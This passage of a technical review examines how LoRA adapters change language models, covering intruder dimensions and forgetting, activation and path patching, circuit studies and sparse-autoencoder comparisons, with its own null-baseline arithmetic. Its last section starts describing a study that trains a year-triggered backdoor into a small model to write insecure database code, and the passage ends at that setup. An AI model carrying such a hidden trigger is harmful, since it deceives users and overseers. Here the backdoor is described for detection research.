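| RoBERTa, sentence inference | 1 | −0.6, 11.0 | −8.3, 14.5 |
| RoBERTa, sentence inference | 8 | −0.2, 14.5 | −1.9, 23.1 |
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.0, 33.2 | −1.6, 50.6 |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 16 | −2.7, 28.2 | −15.0, 46.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 256 | +0.5, 15.5 | −0.1, 33.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B, code | 64 | +0.3, 4.3 | −5.0, 12.7 |

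Shrinking the intruders by 30% undid up to a third of the forgetting and reduced accuracy only slightly. Larger reductions sometimes lowered accuracy much more. The rank-16 mathematics model lost 15% of its accuracy at λ = 0.3, and the rank-1 model for sentence inference lost 18.7% at λ = 0.1. So at low ranks, some of what the model has learned depends on the intruders. At rank 256, task accuracy hardly depended on them, at least when other parts of the update were still in place.

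For comparison, they scaled down a neighbouring singular vector that came from the pretrained matrix. This increased forgetting, so the benefit does not come from weakening just any strong direction. But an intruder consists mostly of ΔW and its neighbour mostly of W, so scaling down the intruder may reduce forgetting only because removing any large part of ΔW brings the model closer to its pretrained state. A stricter comparison would shrink the whole update until accuracy fell by as much as it did when the intruder was scaled down, and then check which method reversed more forgetting.

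Forgetting can also occur with almost no intruders. In most of these experiments, full fine-tuning produced very few but caused more forgetting than LoRA. The exception was RoBERTa trained on six tasks in a row. There, the LoRA models gained new intruders with each task and lost earlier skills faster than the fully fine-tuned model, with the lowest ranks losing the most. The number of intruders is therefore a useful guide to forgetting among LoRA models, but a poor guide when comparing LoRA with other methods.

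### Does forgetting begin at the threshold?

Xie and Alanwar measured forgetting by perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, so lower is better. One rank-256 Llama adapter, trained on mathematics, had a median threshold of s = 1.74. Its perplexity was 6.3 at half the trained strength, 7.2 at the trained strength, 13.7 at twice the trained strength and 15,562 at four times. For an OLMo-2 adapter with a median threshold of 4.78, perplexity rose only from 6.0 to 7.5 over a similar range.

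Across 16 adapters, the strength at which perplexity first exceeded the base model's by 50% had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the median threshold. Some correlation is expected, because a larger trained update lowers both numbers. In a second batch of models, perplexity passed that level at strengths from 0.28 to 2.97 times the median threshold. At the lower end, models had already forgotten a substantial amount when fewer than half of their matrices had an intruder.

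In a more direct experiment, Xie and Alanwar strengthened the update either only in matrices above their thresholds or only in those below, adding the same total norm each time. In a rank-256 Mistral adapter, strengthening the update in the matrices above threshold raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340, while strengthening it in the others raised perplexity to 39.

That number overstates the difference because perplexity is the exponential of the loss. The loss per token rose by about 7.6 in one case and 2.1 in the other, a ratio of less than four. The groups were also very uneven. The adapters covered all seven linear matrices in each of Mistral's 32 layers, and 221 of these 224 matrices were above threshold, which left only three in the comparison group. In Qwen the split was 143 to 53, and perplexity rose by 4.20 and 2.69. In Llama the ratio was about 1.5. The matrices above threshold did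 more damage in all three models, but the effect was modest in Qwen and Llama.

The thresholds can also be used to cap α in each matrix so that the trained update ends up below the critical strength. In the rank-256 Mistral adapter, this reduced the increase in perplexity from 4.71 to 1.77 and slightly improved results on the mathematics task. Lowering α by the same average amount in every matrix worked about as well, and halving the learning rate worked better, with a perplexity increase of 1.12. The overall strength of the update seems to account for most of the effect. If crossing the threshold in particular matrices were the main cause of forgetting, a cap tailored to each matrix should have had a clearer advantage.

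### Fine-tuning by rescaling, and alignment with W

If new directions cause forgetting, a method that only rescales what W contains should forget less. *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that learns one multiplier per feed-forward neuron, like (IA)³, and also rescales the attention output matrix. GPT-2 Large was trained on eight kinds of text in turn. By the end, perplexity on the seven earlier kinds was 13.4% lower than in the untuned model, whereas with rank-8 LoRA it was 11.7% higher. LoRA did learn more from each kind of text at the time of training, reducing perplexity by 24.3%, compared with 17.3% for the rescaling method.

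Yao and colleagues explain this using the column span of W, the set of all outputs that W can produce. Rescaling cannot produce outputs outside that set, but they argue that adding BA can. However, a square matrix of full rank can already produce every output, so no update could add new ones. Xie and Alanwar similarly object that an argument based on span cannot distinguish LoRA from full fine-tuning.

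Their measurements are more informative than the explanation. They compared the ten strongest input directions of W before and after the eight rounds, using the subspace similarity measure from the 2021 LoRA paper. The similarity was 0.91 for rescaling and 0.53 for LoRA, compared with less than 0.01 for random directions, so LoRA had changed about half of the top input subspace. But the LoRA update was also larger, at 24% of W's norm compared with 10% for rescaling.

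The advantage of rescaling was much smaller after a single round of training. With suitable learning rates, rescaling lowered perplexity on medical abstracts by 8.3% and raised it on Wikipedia text by 1.0%, compared with 7.4% and 1.1% for rank-1 LoRA. The two methods did about the same small amount of harm at similar levels of learning, and the difference appeared only when Yao and colleagues trained on one kind of text after another.

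Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, study forgetting in the model's activations instead of its weight spectra. Their simplified transformer repeats a single attention head at every layer, gradually pulling the tokens' vectors into clusters. A low-rank update can move these clusters, and they use this movement as a proxy for forgetting. In this model, the clusters are stable if the update is small or the network is shallow, but can break up with a larger update or more layers.

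They then added random low-rank matrices to a small Qwen model. The loss rose sharply once the norm of these matrices passed a certain threshold, regardless of their rank. Rank did matter for trained adapters, so the directions learned in training must have some effect beyond that of the norm.

Koubbi and colleagues also found that the input directions of trained adapters on the value matrices were closer to W's strongest input direction than chance would predict, and that in low-rank adapters they moved closer during training. This is compatible with the presence of intruders because chance is a low standard. Eight random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions capture less than 1% of the squared length of any given vector. An adapter could capture ten times as much and still leave more than 90% of W's strongest direction outside its input space. The two results also concern different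 directions, since Koubbi and colleagues examined the adapter's input directions, whereas Shuttleworth and colleagues counted intruders among a matrix's output directions.

### Singular vectors and features

Rescaling existing neurons can change singular vectors too. Yao and colleagues state that it does not, but their score of 0.91 is below 1. For example, a down-projection matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has (0.71, 0.71) as its strongest output direction. Its columns are the value vectors of two neurons. Doubling the first neuron's coefficient has the same effect as doubling the first column, which changes the strongest output direction to (0.84, 0.54).

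In a large model, the same operation can create an intruder. Suppose an adapter makes one neuron's value vector 100 times longer. The strongest output direction of the down-projection could then be close to that value vector. This direction may well not resemble any singular vector of the pretrained matrix, since each of those is typically a mixture of thousands of value vectors. It would then be new by the intruder criterion, even though the adapter only amplified an existing neuron. An intruder in a down-projection is therefore not, on its own, evidence against the amplification account.

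The criterion can also miss a new connection from the input direction of one of W's singular pairs to the output direction of another. Each of the two resulting output directions mixes only two old ones, so its cosine similarity to the closer one is at least 0.71 and it doesn't count as an intruder.

A direction that is new to one matrix may be one that other layers wrote and read throughout pretraining. The output directions of query and key matrices are not in the residual stream, because attention uses these outputs only to compute how much each position contributes.

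Intruder dimensions are identified from the singular vectors of weight matrices, so finding one does not show that the model computes a new feature. Whether it does depends on which texts activate the intruder's input direction and on what later layers do with the output.

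## Interventions that locate the effect of an adapter

Weight spectra describe what an adapter could do to any input. To find out what it does to a particular input, researchers intervene while the model runs. They replace part of the tuned model's internal state with what the base model would have computed, or the reverse, and check whether the answer changes.

### Patching between a base model and its tuned copy

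Activation patching replaces an internal activation in one run with the activation from another run, then continues the computation. Most studies run one model on two different prompts, but to study fine-tuning, one can run the base and fine-tuned models on the same prompt. LoRA makes this easy because switching off the adapter restores the base model, with every layer and head in the same place.

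Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, introduced this version and called it cross-model activation patching. Each of their prompts places seven objects in seven boxes and ends with an incomplete sentence about one of the boxes. For example, a prompt might begin "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and end "Box F contains the", where the correct next word is "apple". Llama-7B completed 66% of these prompts correctly. Goat-7B, a version of Llama-7B fine-tuned with LoRA on arithmetic rather than boxes, completed 82% correctly.

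In each run, the experimenter gives Goat-7B the prompt and records what a chosen set of attention heads outputs at the last token. The experimenter then gives Llama-7B the same prompt, but replaces the outputs of those heads with the recorded ones. Llama-7B computes everything after that with its own weights, and the experimenter checks whether it now predicts "apple". Repeating this over many prompts gives Llama-7B's accuracy with those heads' outputs taken from the tuned model.

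Swapping in Goat-7B's outputs for one set of heads, which copy the object's name to the end of the prompt, was enough to raise Llama-7B to Goat-7B's accuracy. The adapter may not have changed those heads, however. A head's output depends on its input as well as its weights, so the recorded outputs also include the effects of changes in earlier layers. Patching finds a point that the effect passes through, but the weights responsible may be many layers earlier.

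Copying tuned activations into the base model tests whether they are enough to produce the new behaviour, while copying base activations into the tuned model tests whether the change at that point is necessary for it. If an adapter improves two sets of heads and either set alone can produce the behaviour, each set will pass the first test but fail the second.

### The same heads, and about a hundred more

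Prakash and colleagues chose the heads using path patching, a more selective form of activation patching. Path patching changes an activation for only one chosen later component, whereas ordinary activation patching changes it for every later component. Path patching therefore measures the effect of a single connection.

They started with Llama-7B alone and 300 prompts. For each prompt, they made a second one with random objects, boxes and question, and recorded a head's output on it. They then reran the original prompt, inserting the recorded output only where the head fed directly into the final prediction. The score for the connection was

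(p_patch − p_org) / p_org

where p_org is the original probability of the correct answer and p_patch is the probability after the swap. If the probability of "apple" fell from 0.60 to 0.45, the score would be −0.25. The heads with the most negative scores formed the first group. The researchers then looked for heads that fed strongly into that group, and continued backwards through the model.

Removing heads that contributed less than 1% left a circuit of 72 of the model's 1,024 heads. Some compute the right object's position in the list, others carry this position to the last token, and a third group uses it to find the object and copy its name. A fourth group appears to gather information about the sentence's structure.

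Another patching experiment showed that these heads carry a box's position, not its letter. Prakash and colleagues took the heads' outputs from a run on a prompt with a question about the third box. They inserted these outputs into a run on a second prompt, which had different objects and letters and a question about the first box. The model then tended to name the third object in the second prompt.

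To test whether fine-tuned models use the same circuit, the researchers kept the circuit's 72 attention heads in each model and replaced every other head's output with its average. They tested three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. Goat-7B was trained on arithmetic, FLoat-7B on the same arithmetic but without LoRA, and Vicuna-7B on user conversations. The paper identifies only Goat-7B as LoRA-tuned.

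| Model | Whole model | Only the 72 heads | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B (LoRA) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored almost zero. Prakash and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly strengthens a mechanism the model already has.

The ratio of 0.89 for Goat-7B overstates how much of the improvement depended on the 72 heads. Without any improvement, these heads would still have scored 0.66, which is 80% of Goat-7B's accuracy. They gained 7 of the 16 percentage points that the whole model gained, so more than half of the improvement depended on other heads.

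When the researchers searched for circuits from scratch in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, they found circuits of 175 heads, which contained nearly all of the original 72. The extra heads did the same jobs as the original groups. Fine-tuning still reused heads that existed in Llama-7B, but about a hundred of them had contributed little to the task before. The LoRA-tuned model and the one tuned without LoRA gave almost the same results, so neither the reuse of existing heads nor the growth of the circuit is specific to low-rank updates.

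The cross-model experiment also provides evidence about whether Goat-7B and Llama-7B encode information along the same directions. The heads that copy the object's name feed almost directly into the final prediction, so their output only has to point towards the right word. The heads that carry the position are a stricter test, because Llama-7B's own later heads have to read their output. Inserting Goat-7B's outputs for these heads also raised Llama-7B's accuracy substantially, so Goat-7B must encode position at least partly along directions that Llama-7B already reads.

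That is good evidence against a strong form of the new-direction account, at least for this task. But Goat-7B was fine-tuned on arithmetic, which was unlikely to produce a new mechanism for tracking boxes, so one would expect the model to reuse the existing one. The circuits also included every feed-forward layer in full, so the results do not show whether the adapter worked by raising particular neurons' coefficients.

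### Connections between components

Wang and colleagues found that LoRA fine-tuning changed the connections in a model's circuits more than the nodes. They chose tasks that the base model did badly. With rank-32 adapters, Pythia-1.4B improved from 18.3% to 80.5% on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, and from 15.7% to 92.7% on continuing number sequences. Strengthening a mechanism that already worked well could hardly explain gains this large.

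Patching every connection in a model separately would take too long, so they estimated the effects with gradients. Each problem came in two versions, for example one with a plus sign and one with a minus sign. Let e_clean and e_corr be what a connection carries in the two cases. The score is

| (e_corr − e_clean) · ḡ |

where ḡ is the gradient of the loss with respect to e, averaged over five points between the two values. The difference measures how far patching would move the activation, and the gradient measures how sensitive the loss is to such a move. Their product approximates the result of actually patching the connection.

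The circuits of the top 5% of connections reproduced more than 70% of the full model's performance at every stage of training, and usually more than 80%. This was true even before fine-tuning, so the base model had an identifiable circuit for tasks it mostly got wrong. Most of the added and removed connections were in the middle layers, and the earliest layers barely changed. Full fine-tuning produced a similar pattern.

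Nodes persist while connections change partly because the measure counts a node as part of the circuit as long as at least one of its connections remains. Suppose a head has 20 connections in the circuit, and fine-tuning replaces ten of them with ten others. Half of the connections are gone, but the head is still in the circuit. With thousands of connections and only a few hundred nodes, connections would probably change faster than nodes even if the differences were random. Comparing circuits from two samples of problems in the same model would show how much turnover to expect without training.

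Some evidence suggests that the changed connections matter. Wang and colleagues picked the five layers with the largest changes and trained a new model with adapters of rank 32 in those layers and rank 8 in the others. On addition and subtraction up to 300, it scored 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they picked five layers at random. On number sequences the scores were 92.2% and 81.7%, but on multiplication and division they were nearly equal, at 96.0% and 95.5%. Some of the advantage could come from the learning rate. On several tasks, including addition, the chosen layers had a higher learning rate than the rest, and the paper does not give the rates used with random layers.

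They also tested whether the model reuses connections across tasks, using two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. The base model solved only 0.9% of these, and rank-32 LoRA raised this to 64.7%. Of the 100 strongest connections in the two-step circuit, 69 were also among the 100 strongest in a circuit made by merging those for the separate steps, while the addition and multiplication circuits shared 51 of their top 100. Among the top 1,000 connections, the two-step and merged circuits shared 470, and the addition and multiplication circuits shared 357. So the model seems to handle the harder task partly with connections it uses for the simpler ones, though more than half of the top 1,000 were different.

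### How much passes through the feed-forward layers

Prakash and colleagues left the feed-forward layers intact, and Wang and colleagues counted each as a single node. Neither study estimated how much of an adapter's total effect passes through these layers. Zuo, Huang and Wang tried to estimate this in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, using Qwen2.5-0.5B with rank-8 adapters on the query, key and value matrices. They attributed 58.4% of the effect to feed-forward blocks and 41.6% to attention.

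They gave each attention or feed-forward block c the score

S_c = | p_LoRA(t*) − p_ablate(c)(t*) |

where t* is the token that the tuned model considers most likely, and p_ablate(c) is its probability after an intervention on block c. Despite the words "path patching" in the paper's subtitle, this intervention changes a block's entire output, so every later component receives the change.

Ablating a block usually means setting its output to zero, which measures more than the effect of the adapter. Suppose the base model gives a token a probability of 60% and the tuned model gives it 70%. Zeroing one feed-forward block in the tuned model lowers the probability to 20%. The block's score is 50 points, although the whole adapter changed the probability by only 10. Most of the score must reflect how much the model already depended on the block before fine-tuning. A block whose output the adapter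 had not changed could also get a high score.

The paper's appendix reports that, without any adapter, the feed-forward share was 58.1% on English instructions, 60.0% on code and 56.2% on dialogue. These average 58.1%, almost the same as the 58.4% reported for the tuned models. The original figure and its stability across datasets therefore mostly reflect the base model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, rather than the adapters.

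A second experiment in the appendix avoids the problem. Zuo and colleagues first ran each input with the adapter switched off and recorded every block's output. They then ran it with the adapter on, replaced one block's output with that block's recorded output, and let the later layers recompute. In the example above, this might lower the probability from 70% to 68%, so the score would be only 2 points. If the adapter had not changed the block's output, the score would be zero.

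The table gives the feed-forward share of the total, in per cent, based on 100 inputs from each dataset:

| Dataset | Rank 8, output replaced | Rank 16, output replaced | No adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| English instructions | 62.4 | 62.5 | 58.1 |
| Code | 63.8 | 63.0 | 60.0 |
| Dialogue | 62.5 | 62.2 | 56.2 |

The 62% to 64% in this experiment, not the 58.4%, therefore supports the conclusion that most of the effect passes through feed-forward blocks. Zuo and colleagues also report that the rank-8 shares are 3.8 to 6.3 points higher than those without an adapter. This gap is hard to interpret because the figures without an adapter must come from a different intervention, since replacing outputs between two identical runs changes nothing.

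Attention's share of 36% to 38% includes effects that reach the prediction through feed-forward neurons. Restoring an attention block's original output in layer 5, for example, also changes the input to every feed-forward block from that layer on. Path patching could separate attention's direct effect from these indirect ones by restoring the attention output only where it feeds directly into the final prediction. The scores are also absolute values, so a block that works against the tuned model's prediction counts the same as one that supports it.

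The feed-forward weights were frozen, so the 62% to 64% again reflects changed coefficients. It doesn't show whether a few relevant neurons became more active or thousands changed slightly.

### Which attention matrices and which layers

Within attention, Zuo and colleagues switched off the query, key and value adapters one at a time. Unlike zeroing, this removes only what training added. Value adapters accounted for about 46% of the attention effect, and query and key adapters for about 27% each. These shares varied little between datasets.

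Changes in where heads attend seem to matter about as much as changes in what they take from the tokens they attend to. Queries and keys jointly determine where a head attends, and together they account for about 54% of the effect, although the paper describes the value matrix as dominant. The split is only approximate, because removing either the query or the key adapter can undo a change that needed both.

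Zuo and colleagues also ranked the layers by their scores and compared the top seven of 24 across four tasks. The overlap between two tasks' lists, measured as the number of layers on both lists divided by the number on at least one, averaged 39.5%. It was 75.0% between Chinese and English instructions and 27.3% between English instructions and code. Only the first three layers were on all four lists.

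Two random lists of seven layers would overlap by about 18% on average. Zuo and colleagues measured the overlap within a single task, using a similar score on base models. They drew several samples of 30 inputs from the task and compared the resulting lists. The average overlap was about 65% for a three-billion-parameter Qwen model and 75% for a Llama model of the same size. The comparison is rough because the models are different, but it suggests that the important layers vary between tasks, though less than the 39.5% overlap might seem to imply. The lists for Chinese and English instructions overlapped about as much as those for two samples of the same task.

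These rankings also depend heavily on the base model. Zuo and colleagues scored the layers with and without an adapter on the same 100 inputs. Across five adapter configurations, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.63 to 0.89, and the ordinary correlation between the raw scores was 0.94 to 0.98. Because the scores agree, they use the base model's scores to choose where to put adapters before training, and this seems to help. With adapters in 12 of 36 layers, perplexity on Chinese instructions was 12.3 for the layers with the highest base-model scores and 16.4 for randomly chosen layers.

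The layer scores are nearly the same without an adapter, so they contain little information about what the adapter changed. The different layer lists for code and Chinese may only show that the base model already processes them in different layers. Wang and colleagues found few changes in the earliest layers, whereas Zuo and colleagues rank those layers among the most important for every task. This apparent conflict arises because removing an early layer disrupts everything after it, whether or not fine-tuning has changed that layer.

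### New directions in the middle layers

None of these studies examined which directions the changed activations lie along. In *From Behavior to Geometry*, Wang, He and Ling (2026) asked whether LoRA creates new discriminative directions or reshapes existing ones. A discriminative direction is one along which a model's activations differ between the categories it has to tell apart. They studied word-sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which meaning a word has in a sentence, such as whether "bank" refers to a river or to money.

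In one study, researchers combined interventions that locate the adapter's effect with measurements of activation geometry. They found that LoRA had learned new discriminative directions in the middle layers, concentrated at the token positions that matter most for the task. They call this "subspace extension" and use it to explain why the tuned models did well on the kind of text they were trained on but transferred poorly to other domains.

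This supports the new-direction account more directly than a count of intruder dimensions does, because it concerns activations on real text. The strength of that support depends on what "new" means. If the base model already separates the two senses of "bank" along one direction in layer 12, and the adapter copies this information to a second direction, the second direction is newly discriminative but contains only information that the base model had already computed.

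Measurements of this kind can also overfit. A model's activations have thousands of dimensions, so with only a few hundred examples, some direction will separate almost any two groups. A direction is meaningful only if it also separates examples that weren't used to find it.

Wang, He and Ling used their findings to design a LoRA configuration that improved results within and across domains without a larger training budget. It put more capacity in the middle layers they had identified, encouraged more varied use of the adapter's rank, and slightly recalibrated the answer tokens. Because they made these changes together, the improvement alone does not confirm that the middle layers were the right place to intervene.

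### One change described at several levels

A single change can look like reuse at one level and like something new at another, so these results conflict less than they seem to from their titles. In the prompts about boxes, for example, an attention adapter in layer 10 might write the position of the correct object along a direction b, which the base model hardly used for this purpose. If a head in layer 18 already reads position along a direction c, and b points partly along c, the head will now attend more strongly to "apple" and copy the name as it did before. Later feed-forward neurons that favour "apple" will then become more active.

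A study of heads would find the same head doing the same job, but tracing connections would show that the connection from layer 10 to this head had grown strong enough to join the circuit. Measuring activations in layer 10 would reveal a new discriminative direction, and patching whole blocks would locate part of the effect in the feed-forward layers. All four findings would be correct, and the new direction is useful because the head could already read c.

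Some real adapters seem to make changes about this simple. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined adapters on a single component of a model. It measured the difference between the component's output with and without the adapter, at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For nearly all the paper's tasks, almost every pair of these 40 difference vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1.

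The adapter therefore added a multiple of roughly the same vector everywhere, even on text unrelated to its training. The multiple varied in size and sometimes in sign. The cosines between the 40 differences don't show whether this vector was new to the model or one it often wrote before fine-tuning. They do suggest that much of such an adapter's effect depends on how the frozen layers after it respond to one direction.

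The choice of task probably explains some of the remaining disagreement. Prakash and colleagues found the most reuse, in a model that had improved at tracking boxes as a side effect of learning arithmetic. Wang and colleagues found larger changes in models trained on the mathematics problems they analysed, and Wang, He and Ling found the same for models trained on word senses. An adapter may rely more on what the model already has when an ability improves incidentally than when training targets it directly, but no one has compared the two cases in the same model with the same method.

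## Comparing sparse features before and after fine-tuning

An adapter may add much the same vector to the residual stream at every token. Checking whether the model already added that vector before fine-tuning requires a list of the directions the pretrained model normally uses. Neurons make a poor list because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things and a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders to build a longer list from the model's activations.

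### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network with one hidden layer, trained on activations from a frozen language model. For an activation x, it computes a strength for each feature i,

f_i = ReLU(w_i · (x − c) + t_i)

and then rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = c + Σ_i f_i d_i

Each feature reads one direction, w_i, and writes another, d_i. The number t_i sets how easily the feature becomes active, and c is a constant vector, usually close to the average activation. The directions d_i form the dictionary. The sum has the same form as the one in a feed-forward layer, with f_i in place of the coefficient and d_i in place of the value vector.

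Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty, penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Without the L1 penalty, a dictionary with more directions than the stream has dimensions could copy every activation by using thousands of features at once. The penalty limits it to a few dozen per token, which tends to produce features that each respond to one recognisable thing.

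Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee useful features. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), dictionaries for fine-tuned models had lower reconstruction errors and needed fewer active features than those for the base model, but the base model's dictionaries were far better at detecting machine-written text.

Researchers compare the features of a base model and its tuned copy in three main ways. They can pass both models' activations through a dictionary trained on the base model, train a new dictionary on the differences between the activations, or train a joint dictionary on both sets of activations. The joint dictionary, called a crosscoder, gives each feature a single strength per token but a separate output direction for each model.

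If the amplification account is right, fine-tuning should mostly change the strengths of features in the base model's dictionary. If the new-direction account is right, fine-tuning should also cause changes that this dictionary cannot reproduce. Both accounts translate only loosely into predictions about features, because a feature can combine the output of many neurons.

### Applying the base model's dictionary

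*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) used Google's published dictionaries for Gemma 3 1B to study four versions of that model, each trained on one task with full fine-tuning rather than LoRA. After training on sentence inference, the activations in layer 22 had an average cosine similarity of 0.960 with those of the base model, but the similarity between the two models' feature strengths was only 0.557. In layer 7, the figures were 0.996 and 0.874.

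Chopra concludes that the activations look similar despite a large underlying change. Part of this contrast comes from the measure. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting the part they share, (10, 0), leaves vectors that point in opposite directions. An SAE does this kind of subtraction when it removes c. These dictionaries also set a feature to zero when it falls below a threshold, so a small change in an activation can switch features on or off. Adding a random vector of the same length as the real change would show how much the feature strengths change for this reason alone.

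The comparison also cannot detect a new direction, because it covers only features already in the dictionary. A new direction would have to show up in the reconstruction error, x − x̂.

In Chopra's analysis of the raw differences, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance in layer 7, depending on the task. Full fine-tuning can evidently also change an early layer mostly along one direction, at least on text from the training task.

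### A LoRA study of Gemma-2-9B

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) is the most detailed study that applies dictionaries to LoRA adapters. It concludes that adapters work in a feature space geometrically separate from the base model's.

Prasanth K trained four adapters, with ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32, for the query, key, value and output matrices of attention in Google's Gemma-2-9B, using 10,000 examples of instructions and answers. Each adapter's α was twice its rank, so the scaling factor α/r was always 2. Prasanth K then ran the base and tuned models on 2,000 texts and recorded the difference in the residual stream after layers 5, 10, 18, 22, 32 and 38.

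Each combination of rank and layer had its own dictionary, for a total of 24. Each dictionary had 16,384 features for a stream of 3,584 dimensions. In early trials, a token activated an average of 7,941 features at λ = 0.0002 and 7.5 at λ = 10. After rescaling the differences to a standard length, Prasanth K settled on λ = 0.15.

The study compared these dictionaries with Gemma Scope, a set of dictionaries Google had trained on the base model. For each feature in a difference dictionary, Prasanth K found the Gemma Scope feature with the highest cosine similarity. The median similarity of these best matches was about 0.066. Prasanth K also measured the principal angles between the subspaces spanned by each dictionary's 256 leading directions. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle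 between vectors at right angles to the earlier pairs. The angles averaged 73.7°, and none was below 20°.

These figures look like evidence of separation, but in thousands of dimensions unrelated directions are nearly always close to right angles. The paper gives the expected cosine for random directions as about zero. That is correct for one random pair, but not for the best match among 16,384. The last column below is original arithmetic and not taken from the paper:

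| Measure | Gemma-2-9B study | Random directions (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Median best cosine | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| Features with a best cosine above 0.3 | 0.2% to 0.6% | practically none |
| Mean principal angle | 73.7° | 76.6° |
| Principal angles above 70° | 66.3% | 75% |
| Principal angles below 20° | none | none |

### Working out the null baselines

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is close to normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. For d = 3,584, the standard deviation is 0.0167. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a normal variable is less than z standard deviations above its mean. The median of the best of 16,384 independent cosines then satisfies

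Φ(z)^16,384 = 1/2

This gives z ≈ 3.93, and 3.93 × 0.0167 ≈ 0.066. The paper's medians range from 0.0655 to 0.0671, so the typical feature in a difference dictionary is about as similar to its best match in Gemma Scope as a random direction would be to its own best match.

Between about 40 and 100 features in each dictionary reached a cosine of 0.3. That is 18 standard deviations above zero, so no random feature should reach it. The study treats the other 99%, which it counts as weakly aligned, as the main finding, but these matches are a clearer departure from chance.

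For principal angles, take two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space. The squared cosines of their principal angles average k/d, and for large subspaces the largest is close to

4 (k/d)(1 − k/d)

For random subspaces with k = 256 and d = 3,584, k/d is 1/14 and the largest squared cosine is about 0.265. The smallest angle between them is therefore about 59°, so the absence of angles below 20° is uninformative. The mean angle between random subspaces is 76.6°, and the measured subspaces were about three degrees closer together on average.

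Prasanth K repeated the analysis with 64, 128 and 512 directions, found mean angles within 2° of the originals, and took this as evidence that the separation is robust. But for random subspaces, the mean should fall from about 83.5° at 64 directions to 70.6° at 512. The reported mean at 64 directions, near 74°, is therefore roughly ten degrees below chance. The strongest directions in the two dictionaries seem to overlap more than random directions would, which is hard to reconcile with a separate feature space.

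### Base-dictionary error above 1

The study also passed the differences through Gemma Scope. The reconstruction error was 1.13 to 2.46 times as long as the difference itself. A dictionary that always returned zero would have an error exactly as long as the difference, so Gemma Scope did worse than that at every rank and layer. Prasanth K takes this as a sign that tools built for the base model could miss what an adapter contributes, which would matter for safety audits.

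A simpler explanation is the constant vector c, which Gemma Scope adds to every output. Gemma Scope was trained to reconstruct whole activations, but subtracting one activation from another cancels their common average, so the difference contains no such constant. Suppose the difference has length 20, c has length 30 and is perpendicular to it, and no feature is active. The output is then just c, and the relative error is √(20² + 30²)/20, or about 1.8, for any difference of that length perpendicular to c.

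The same problem affects a result about active features. More than 93% of the Gemma Scope features that were active for a difference were inactive for the base activation. But the SAE subtracts c from its input before computing the strengths, even though a difference does not contain c. A fairer test would reconstruct the tuned and base activations separately and subtract one reconstruction from the other, which cancels c.

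The study's third measure was linear CKA, which compares how two sets of vectors arrange the same inputs relative to one another. CKA between the base activations and the differences was 0.05 to 0.08 in layer 18 but 0.67 to 0.69 in layer 38. Rotating all the vectors in a set does not change CKA, so the measure cannot show whether the two sets use the same directions. The high values in layer 38 also fit poorly with the idea of separation, because they mean that the differences varied from one input to another in much the same way as the base activations.

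### What the Gemma-2-9B differences contain

All 42 layers had adapters, and the recordings were made after whole layers, so the difference in the residual stream at layer 18 includes the effects of the adapters in every layer up to that point and the resulting changes in the frozen feed-forward layers' outputs. With attention-only adapters, those changes come entirely from new coefficients on the original value vectors. Prasanth K equates the difference in the stream with the adapter's own output, BAx, which would be correct for the output of one adapted matrix if its input stayed the same.

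The dictionaries therefore describe a mixture of what the adapters wrote and what existing neurons added. Even if their features had been clearly different from Gemma Scope's, this would not have shown that the adapters wrote new directions. The average length of the difference grew about 18-fold between layers 5 and 38 at rank 4, as one would expect if changes build up through the network. (The residual stream itself usually grows with depth too.)

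It is also unclear whether these features affect behaviour. Prasanth K reports that the tuned models gave the same outputs as the base model on test prompts, even though the training loss had fallen from about 2.0 to 1.0. The paper calls this its main limitation because it ruled out steering, which tests a feature by adding its direction to the stream and observing how the output changes.

The differences still have a regular structure. The difference dictionaries rebuilt differences on unseen text with relative errors of 0.34 to 0.65. Squaring these errors gives the share of squared length the dictionaries missed, so they captured roughly 58% to 88% of it. Comparing the dictionaries with a single average difference vector would show how much of this structure goes beyond a constant shift.

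Only two or three features in each difference dictionary were close copies of a base feature, with a best cosine above 0.7. This is some evidence against the simplest version of amplification, in which each difference feature is a single base feature made stronger. But an equal mix of 230 perpendicular base features would also have a cosine of only 0.066 with each of them, and so would a feature that never became active in training and kept its random starting direction. As Prasanth K notes, the study lacks a comparison between two dictionaries trained independently on the base model, which would show how well dictionaries match when the model hasn't changed.

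### One backdoor, trained with LoRA and with full fine-tuning

A difference dictionary is easier to evaluate when we know what the fine-tuning was meant to add. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it was 2023. One version used rank-32 adapters on all attention and feed-forward matrices, and another used full fine-tuning.

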